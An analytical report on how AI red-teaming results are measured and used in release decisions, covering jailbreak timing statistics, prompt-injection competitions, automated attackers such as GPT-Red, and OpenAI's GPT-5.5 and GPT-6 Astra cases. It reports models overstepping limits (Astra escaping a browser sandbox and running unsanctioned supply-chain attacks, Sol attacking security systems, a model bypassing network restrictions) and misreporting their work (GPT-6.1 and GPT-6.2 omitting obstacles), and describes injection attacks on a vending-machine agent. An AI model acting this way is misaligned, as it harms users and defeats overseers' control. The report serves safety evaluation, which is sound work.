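*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI attacker gains by learning from its attempts to get a model to break its developer's instructions. In one setup, the attacker made a number of independent attempts. In the other, it made the same number in sequence and could use what it had learned from each response. The attacker that learned succeeded in more cases, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. The 93 per cent figure assumes that the attacker learns nothing, so it may be too low for a skilled attacker. It may also be too high for one who keeps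 rewording a bad idea.

### Time to first success

Counting attempts gives a message typed in ten seconds the same weight as an attack that took a week to prepare. Testers can instead record the time to first success, meaning how long they worked before an attack reached its goal. For example, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

The time one team takes to achieve a breakthrough gives a very imprecise estimate of the average time needed. If a team has the same chance of a breakthrough in every hour, a single success after six hours is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours. Several teams attacking the same version would give a much better estimate.

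An estimate of how long a team needs to succeed has to include the teams that find nothing. Suppose five teams have up to 40 hours each. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 30 hours, and the other two run out of time. The average for the successful teams is 17 hours, which makes the product look weaker than it is. Dividing the total of 131 hours by the three successes gives about 44 hours per success, which includes the time the other two teams spent.

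One team's failure to break a safeguard gives only a lower limit on the average time needed to break it. In 40 hours, FAR.AI found no attack that defeated every layer of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. On the same assumption of a constant chance per hour, this rules out an average time below about 13 hours at the 95 per cent level. It does not rule out an average of 14 hours, which would not deter anyone planning months of work on a weapon.

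The chance of a breakthrough probably changes during a test. Testers spend their first hours learning how the product works, and may then make quick progress before running out of ideas. To compare one team's time with another's, readers also need to know whether the hours are per team or per person, and whether a team arrived with automated tools, since it would then have done some of the work beforehand.

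### From testers' hours to attackers' costs

Hours of testing are more useful when a developer can relate them to the effort an attacker would be willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, the developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much time a malicious user would need to find holes in the safeguards, then puts that estimate into an "uplift model", where uplift means the risk that the AI adds.

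The developer first estimates the risk without the AI, based on how long a novice would need to cause the harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. The developer then estimates the risk with the AI, first without safeguards and then with them. The result is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded AI and the risk without the AI. The developer can choose how to measure the harm, for example as expected deaths or financial damage per year.

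Some invented numbers show how the model works:

| Situation | Time needed | People per year willing to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,000 hours | 10 |
| AI without safeguards | 1,000 hours | 40 |
| AI with safeguards that take 300 hours to defeat | 1,300 hours | 25 |

Without safeguards, the AI would lead to 30 more attempts per year. The safeguards prevent 15 of these, so releasing the product still adds 15. To calculate the expected harm, the developer would also need to estimate how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage it would do.

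The 300-hour figure is the most questionable number, because it is based on the assumption that attackers need about as long as the testers. A novice might take ten times as long as an expert, or might never succeed. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, nobody else needs to spend the 300 hours, and the estimate returns to the full 30 additional attempts. A developer should therefore run the model twice, once for attackers who have to find their own jailbreak and once for attackers who can copy one.

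Nobody can measure people's willingness to spend the time either, since very few have ever tried to make a biological weapon. If 35 people rather than 25 would accept 1,300 hours of work, the safeguards would prevent only five attempts. In this example, misjudging ten people's willingness matters as much as a large error in the red team's measurements.

Besides spending time, attackers may have to replace banned accounts and worry that OpenAI will report them to the police. Testers who are exempt from bans face neither problem, so counting only their hours makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Converting those hours into wages, however, can make the safeguards look stronger than they are. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would cost a company $30,000, but someone working unpaid on their own project wouldn't spend that money.

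The model is still useful because the developer has to state these assumptions to use it, and other people can then vary them and see how the result changes. The model can't reliably forecast attacks from a few days of red-teaming.

### After the patch

The effort an attacker needs also depends on whether old attacks still work. OpenAI patched the seven universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found in ChatGPT agent, which made the system safer but the test results harder to interpret. The published results showed how hard the unpatched system was to break, but not how long it would take to find an eighth jailbreak after the patches.

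Retesting, as in OpenAI's months of work with UK AISI, can partly answer this objection. If the same team needs more effort to break each new version, the patches are probably doing more than blocking individual attacks.

As evidence of rising effort, OpenAI says that the attacks had to become sophisticated, but it did not publish the hours spent on each round. Those figures would have been informative even from a small sample. If the patches made no difference and nothing else changed, four rounds would take successively longer by chance only once in 24 cases. Two rounds would be much weaker evidence. With a constant chance of success per hour and no improvement in the safeguards, the second round would still take at least twice as long as the first in one case out of three.

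A team may also slow down because it has used up its best ideas. Experience with the product tends to make a team faster, so rising times are stronger evidence that the product has become harder to break if the team has clearly become more skilled. Bringing in new testers for the last round would help show why the first team slowed down. If the new testers break the product quickly, the first team had probably run out of ideas.

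Testers can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams attack the same version separately. Say the first team finds eight flaws and the second finds six, with four on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws and that there are about 12 in total. The teams have found ten between them, leaving about two. If their lists had only one flaw in common, the estimated total would be 48. These estimates tend to be too low because both teams will find the easiest flaws first.

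Retesting covers only the safeguards that testers return to. The year after its long collaboration with OpenAI on biology, UK AISI still broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours.

### Small teams and crowds

Public competitions can supply more attack attempts than a small team can make. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's month-long challenge of spring 2025, in which contestants attacked simulated agents directly as users and indirectly through planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week competition that tested only indirect injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user.

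| | Spring 2025 challenge | Indirect injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the 2025 challenge, contestants got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce. They made an average of almost 1,900 attempts for each combination of model and scenario, which makes the result less surprising. If every combination were equally vulnerable and each attempt had a 3.4 per cent chance of success, a team that tried each combination 20 times would still expect to fail on about half of them.

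Dziemian and colleagues also found that the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If contestants had been running out of working attacks, the curves would have flattened. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so contestants could score again by changing a few words of a successful attack. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses.

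The contestants weren't a random sample of attackers. They could choose which scenarios to attack and how much effort to put in, although the organisers hid the models' names to make the choice of model fairer. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One advantage of a competition is that it can find such people without the organisers needing to know in advance who they are.

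These contests made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. In the indirect competition, contestants could read the conversation they were inserting text into, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. That bound doesn't apply to longer attacks, because contestants couldn't adapt their text over several turns of the same conversation.

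The simulated agents also differ from a finished product, which may have monitors, confirmation requests and flaws in its conventional software. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent depended on two such software flaws, so contestants who could only plant text could not have carried it out. A developer that can afford both should use a crowd to compare models and find successful techniques, and have a small team with more time and access test the complete product.

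### What a rate per attempt leaves out

A success rate can change fourfold depending on what counts as an attempt. Contestants in the indirect competition could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. The 2025 challenge has a similar discrepancy. Its overall success rate is 12.7 per cent in a table comparing types of attack, probably because its organisers divided by user sessions, which can contain several attempts.

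An overall rate also combines very different attacks. In that table, direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 per cent. For breaches of confidentiality, the indirect rate was 29.8 per cent. That figure is more relevant than the overall rate to someone choosing an agent to manage a mailbox, although all the models tested are now old.

Even for one type of attack, the average doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Imagine two agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time across 100 tasks. The first has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any attempt at any task, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one task has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The second always fails on one task and never on the others. Retrying won't help an attacker on the other 99 tasks, but a user who needs the task that fails has no protection. The second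 agent is also much easier to repair, since only one task needs fixing.

Real results often fall between these extremes. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt and 63 per cent of the time within 100 attempts. If each attempt had carried an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 99 per cent. The model therefore seems to have resisted repeated attacks well in some situations and poorly in others.

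Testing with single messages can also rank models wrongly. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a Cisco test of 15 models that compared single prompts with attacks spread over a conversation. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18 to 73 per cent in the longer attacks, and GPT-5.4's rose from the low single digits to almost 25 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, at about 8 per cent. The attacks were attempts by a user to get forbidden help, so the results are more relevant to biological misuse than to data theft.

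In the same test, switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved the model's failure rate in conversations, which was 88 per cent without it. A published rate should therefore come with the model's settings and the number of turns and retries the attacker had.

### Automated attackers

Automated tools can make thousands of attempts, and some learn from each one. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack a group of models that were training at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

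Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the indirect injection competition, using GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model that could write only one attack, without testing it, did about as well as the human contestants. It did considerably better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people.

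This is a large gap, but the summary doesn't include the number of attempts each side made per scenario. GPT-Red's testing tool can also provide information that an outside attacker would rarely have, such as the target's full record of a run and feedback from AI judges. The result shows that automation can search a known scenario very effectively, not that it can replace human testers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red normally places its text at a point its operators have chosen, so it would not have looked for the software flaws that CAISI found. It has also had less training on jailbreaks and longer conversations, so it is less suitable for testing biological safeguards.

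In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack in a simulation, then used it on the real agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Practising on a copy weakens any defence that depends on noticing repeated failures, because failures on the copy never appear in the real product's records. The number of attempts on the live product may therefore greatly understate the attacker's effort.

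OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition, none worked on the new model, though the automated grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, still succeeded in just under 4 per cent of attempts in the same kind of scenario. Fixed sets of attacks generally understate what an adaptive attacker can do.

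The model did worse on attacks that its developers had deliberately made difficult. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of its training. Its resistance in these tests ranged from just over 50 per cent to 89 per cent. Grading errors may account for some of the failures, but a developer that reported only the results on replayed human attacks would have claimed near-perfect resistance.

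### Many successes, few techniques

A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few ideas. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers train a model on such a collection. The study ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

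He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both on three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen before. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with a highest failure rate across the three of 47.5 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for the other copy.

The probable explanation is that the attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already completed the user's task, it earns more rewards by reusing it elsewhere. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could meet the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Wallace and colleagues saw a related problem in early experiments, where an attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow group of techniques. Training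 it against many different defenders made its attacks more varied.

To check the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model identify the techniques in each collection, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those techniques accounted for a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for techniques its collection doesn't yet cover, reached about 0.60. The scores are rough because language models did much of the sorting and grading, but they fit the idea that the larger collection was mostly repeats.

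The evidence for a weaker defence is limited. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) notes that the final test had only 40 tasks, which the researchers selected because simple attacks had already worked on them. The two failure rates represent 19 and 11 tasks. If these were separate samples, a gap that size would arise by chance about 6 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on the statistical test.

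PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. However, two of those three used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, for which the tools had collected almost equal numbers of attacks (1,783 and 1,671), and the results differed by only one or two tasks. In the fourth setup, which used another training method on Qwen3-4B, the larger collection produced a slightly stronger defence. The study therefore shows that more successful attacks don't guarantee a stronger defence, but not that a larger collection usually makes the defence worse.

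Training that accounts for the variety of attacks looks promising. Agents trained with the full PIPETTE method failed on at most 10 per cent of the 40 tasks when attackers had around 250 attempts per task to revise their text. The method also changed how the agents learned to resist, so this result can't be attributed to the variety of attacks alone.

If a red team sorts its successful attacks by technique before counting them, it can use a formula devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate how much it is still missing. If 200 successful attacks use 12 techniques, and four of those techniques appear only once, the chance that the next success will use a new technique is about 4 ÷ 200, or 2 per cent. This estimate applies only while the same testers keep searching in the same way, since a different attacker might start with a technique they would never have tried.

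## From findings to the release decision

When a red team finds a working attack, the developer, not the testers, decides whether to repair the flaw, restrict the product, postpone the release or accept the risk. The testers' influence on that decision depends largely on how early they report and whether the people who approve the release see their findings.

### From a report to a repair

Staff first triage each report, deciding whether it shows a real problem and how urgent it is. In ChatGPT agent's biological red-teaming, they had to either fix the flaw behind each of the 16 high-scoring submissions or decide that the policy allowed the content. Reports of data theft rarely raise the policy question, since no sensible policy lets an agent send a user's mail to a stranger. Staff may instead disagree about whether the attack is realistic, for example whether a user would ever open the page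 that carries it.

Someone then has to reproduce the attack. Because a model's responses vary, a few failed attempts don't disprove a report. If an attack works 30 per cent of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has about a one in six chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report by mistake. Testers can reduce this risk by stating how often the attack worked and on which version.

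Developers can fix the model or the systems around it. OpenAI said it could quickly update ChatGPT agent's monitors with information about new prompt injections. Retraining takes longer and can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so a team a week from launch will probably update the monitor. That protects users sooner, but an attacker who gets around the monitor can fool the model as easily as before.

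The simplest retest is to run the same attack again. If an attack that used to work half the time now fails ten times in a row, the chance of seeing that result when the repair had no effect is only 1 in 1,024. A slightly different attack might still work, so it is better to have the original red team test the repaired system again. Rerunning old attacks on later versions can also show whether another change has undone the repair.

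Staff then summarise the findings for the people who decide on the release, and publish even less. OpenAI's public account of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's decision-makers may therefore know how many of the 16 submissions led to a fix, while outsiders don't.

### Who can stop a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of senior OpenAI staff, considers whether a model has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. If it has, SAG reviews the Safeguards Report and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. SAG makes a recommendation, the chief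 executive or their appointee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

"Sufficiently minimize" is a judgement without a number attached. The framework sets no attack success rate above which OpenAI must delay a product. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI based the judgement on three claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot cause severe harm along the routes in the threat model.
- **Enforcement:** if dangerous help does reach a user, OpenAI will detect this and respond before the harm occurs.
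- **Access control:** security measures reduce the risk that someone steals the helpful-only version.

A red team can disprove the first claim by finding a universal jailbreak but can never fully prove it, so the second claim has to cover whatever the testers missed. OpenAI reported a two-day test of its enforcement process but no test of the third claim, which would require testers to try to steal the model.

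The definition of severe harm also explains why the framework was little help with the data exfiltration half of the red-teaming. A stolen mailbox can ruin its owner, but the damage falls far short of hundreds of billions of dollars. SAG judged the biological safeguards, but OpenAI published no equivalent verdict on prompt injection. The company released the agent even though it had resisted only 67 per cent of attempts to steal data that the agent would have to fetch. The agent also refused only 89 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98 per cent for its predecessor, Operator o3. OpenAI had other protections in place, but a reader can't tell how low either score would have had to be to delay the launch.

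At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 gave the equivalent decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has since replaced that version. Under an agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish its own findings about the company's models, which adds outside pressure, but this right does not let METR delay a release.

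Governments can informally influence release decisions. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in 2026, only customers the White House had approved could use it at first, according to the commentator thezvi.

### ChatGPT agent's classification

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives had told Axios they expected some upcoming models to reach the company's High threshold in biology. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent a month later, it treated the agent as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

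OpenAI based the decision on a small improvement over earlier models, which it already considered "on the cusp" of the threshold. It argued that several improvements can together take a model past the threshold even if each one looks minor. This is a good argument, because a company that compares every model only with the previous one may never notice which model crossed it. If OpenAI was too cautious, some biologists got unnecessary refusals, which is much less harmful than releasing a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

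Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and similar weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them.

OpenAI lists the work of SecureBio, Signature Science and the invited experts, who measured the model's ability, among the evidence for its assessment. VentureBeat's account of the launch attributed OpenAI's classification of the model as High to the red team's findings, which is partly right if "red team" includes these specialists. The people who looked for jailbreaks were testing the safeguards, so their results had no direct bearing on whether the model was High. But the classification made their findings more important, because once OpenAI treated the model as High, its framework required an argument that the safeguards were sufficient, and a universal jailbreak would have undermined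 that argument.

OpenAI made the classification as a precaution, so it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT agent could do. OpenAI did not claim to have proof that the agent could help a novice make a weapon.

### The launch limits

The table gives the main limits OpenAI placed on the agent at launch and the reasons it stated.

| Limit | OpenAI's stated reason | Already in Operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | To keep prompt injections from stealing data saved in earlier conversations | No |
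| Terminal requests limited to fetching images and certain datasets | Extra protection against prompt injections, on top of monitors and filters | No, the terminal was new |
| Watch Mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user stops supervising it | Prompt injections, mistakes and harmful requests | Yes |
| Confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails | Mistakes and prompt injections | Yes |

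OpenAI also blocked the agent from some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

VentureBeat presented the first three limits as direct responses to attacks the red teamers had demonstrated. OpenAI said only that red-teaming had informed its defences, and didn't link any limit to a particular finding. The red teamers' attacks can't be the original reason for Watch Mode, because Operator already had it.

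The other two limits could have come from red-teaming, but engineers could also have foreseen the problem without testing, because an agent that reads strangers' text while holding years of private conversations in memory is an obvious target. Some of the credit may therefore belong to the people who drew up the threat model, which would make the launch weaker evidence that red-teaming works.

A developer that plans to relax its launch limits later could ask its testers to try the looser version in advance, so that it has their findings before customers depend on the new feature.

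### The risks OpenAI accepted

OpenAI named several biological risks that remained after the repairs, and explained why it considered each one acceptable.

| Remaining risk | Why OpenAI accepted it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a new universal jailbreak | It would be hard to find, attackers risk bans, and OpenAI expects to learn of public jailbreaks and respond | Red-teaming by outsiders, and the two-day enforcement test |
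| The policy allows something experts would forbid | The policy errs on the side of refusing | Testers flagged 25 unnecessary refusals |
| A user gathers dangerous information in small pieces | Novices gained little in the quiz trial | Two one-hour quizzes per person |
| Forbidden information appears briefly while the agent works | It is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm | None |
| A trusted customer misuses or fails to protect a less restricted version | Strict vetting and access conditions | None, as the programme had not started |

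The first risk is the most serious. OpenAI's last reason for accepting it applies only to jailbreaks that someone publishes or reports. A jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret will not appear in the bounty programme or on social media, so OpenAI would have to catch the attacker by monitoring accounts and traffic. The evidence for that monitoring was limited to an exercise with unusually conspicuous users.

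In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran of NTI praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence, and for its detailed system card and extensive external red-teaming. But she thought the real test would be how the safeguards performed in use. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user. Speed matters to the enforcement claim, which fails if detection takes longer than the attacker needs. Teran relied on OpenAI's own description of its approach, so her praise is not independent evidence that the safeguards worked.

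### GPT-6.2 Astra, from access to release

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is an unusually clear public example of an outside finding that went through the whole cycle before a release. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

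SecureBio received several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, which made it possible to see what each layer of safeguards contributed. The table shows how often each version refused to help with Advanced Screening Evasion, the task of getting past checks on DNA orders.

| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, as first supplied | 2.1% |
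| Classifiers off, after SecureBio's preliminary report | 100% |
| Full production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |

The first version was a sharp regression from earlier OpenAI models, which had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off. It sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one, then kept helping with ways to evade the screening. SecureBio pointed out that a user might be able to apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence.

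The production classifiers blocked this help throughout, so customers would not have received it from an ordinary request. The repair strengthened a second layer, the model's own refusals, which a user reaches only if the classifiers fail or OpenAI turns them off. SecureBio considers both realistic, since a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may disable them for trusted customers. ChatGPT agent's planned programme for such customers was supposed to keep blocking requests for weaponisation, which would depend heavily on the model's refusals if the classifiers were off.

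SecureBio retested the model on the benchmark that had revealed the problem. The perfect score is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this behaviour, but the model might have learned to refuse one kind of request without becoming more careful about others. The score also doesn't show how well the refusals would hold up against a determined jailbreaker, which was a real concern given the model's weaker resistance to jailbreaks in early tests.

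The change that SecureBio observed may have been OpenAI adjusting the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models, but the system card passage quoted by thezvi doesn't mention SecureBio. Still, the preliminary report probably prompted the new version, given the order of events.

The schedule left a week for the repair and another for the retest, but only four days, including a weekend, between SecureBio's final report and the release. If the retest had uncovered another serious flaw, OpenAI would have had to postpone the release or go ahead without a tested repair. The early report was therefore probably more useful than the final one, and other testers could ask for a similar deadline for preliminary findings.

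SecureBio kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. SecureBio's published principles rule out funding that depends on the results and require it to state publicly when it had too little access to assess something properly. It published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release.

### GPT-5.5 and the unconfirmed repair

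UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 produced forbidden cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

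The institute had shown that the earlier safeguards failed, but it could not confirm that the repair worked. The repair may have worked, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's assurance. Digital Watch does not report whether OpenAI considered a delay. A developer in this position could restrict the affected function until the testers have a working setup, which might take only a few days.

SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 before its release, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It tested the model with the API's biological filter switched off throughout, so its results could not show whether the filter worked. Both organisations disclosed what their tests had left out. Without those disclosures, readers might have assumed that two respected testers had checked the safeguards customers would get.

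### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

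At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because the model could cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. A finding can now stop work months before a release. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs until 28 August. It also introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use.

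OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In the ordinary product, a monitor can pause a task and prompt the user to review the agent's action before it continues. Tasks that run through the API stop instead. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. The article gives no reason for that restriction, which may have had more to do with cost than with safety.

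It is hard to tell what the outside testers changed, because OpenAI does not attribute the Critical classification or any launch limit to a particular outside organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, which fits the classification. The clearest influence on OpenAI's precautions was the Hugging Face incident, which involved other models and happened during testing.

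OpenAI based one of its new tests on that incident. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attacked them in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

UK AISI's results were much less reassuring when it tested Astra before the release without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In simulations, Astra completed unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests, it continued even after its instructions had explicitly ruled out every unlisted target.

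The institute noted that Astra may sometimes have realised it was in a simulation. The two tests also set different tasks, so both results can be correct. Together they show why a developer should not rely on a perfect score in a test modelled on one past failure. Six days after the release, OpenAI made a similar concession in a note added to the system card, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Eastern Eye does not report whether OpenAI had seen the institute's figures when it approved the release, so their effect on the decision is unknown.

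### Why GPT-6.1 Astra never came out

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on accurately telling users what it had done.

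Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. An agent that does this could leak data without an attacker, for instance by uploading a private file to an outside service to finish a task. OpenAI had also made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safety, since a more persistent agent may also be more likely to exceed its limits.

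Internal testing led to this decision, and none of these accounts credits an outside tester. The UK AISI results that Eastern Eye discusses in its article on GPT-6.1 Astra concern the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Mint notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September.

Little is publicly known about the standard the model had to meet for release. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the scores, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was strict or whether the model was so poor that any company would have held it back.

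OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the problems and keep the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The lighter GPT-6.1 Sol did reach customers, since OpenAI compares its prices and its usefulness on paid plans with GPT-6.2 Sol's.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at the time and that its rival Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. There is no evidence that either fact affected the safety decision, but OpenAI had strong reasons to want a new product.

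According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI may have found this problem much milder in the new models, but it has not published the comparison that would show this.

### Legal duties and promises

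In all these cases, OpenAI chose the outside testers, or agreed to work with them, and decided what to do with their findings. Some rules now limit that freedom, but none lets a red team block a release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside tests before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most advanced models for serious risks. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is as safe as one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The code includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks that companies must assess but, like OpenAI's framework, omits theft of an individual user's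 data.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could check parts of the process that outsiders can't see now. If a company's policy promises a safeguards report before every release of a highly capable model, an auditor could ask for the report and check its date. But an auditor checking compliance would probably not ask whether the policy's thresholds are sensible.

According to Engadget, Florida's attorney general has petitioned a state court for a stricter measure, which would prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. If the court agreed, outside scrutiny would begin before there was a finished model to test.

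In September 2026, as Rai reports, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development and stronger safety measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. METR's staff at Anthropic are an early example of such evaluators. Evaluators with that access could follow a report through triage, see which version the engineers repaired and check that somebody retested it before the launch. The promises are voluntary, however, so a company could withdraw the access if it became inconvenient.
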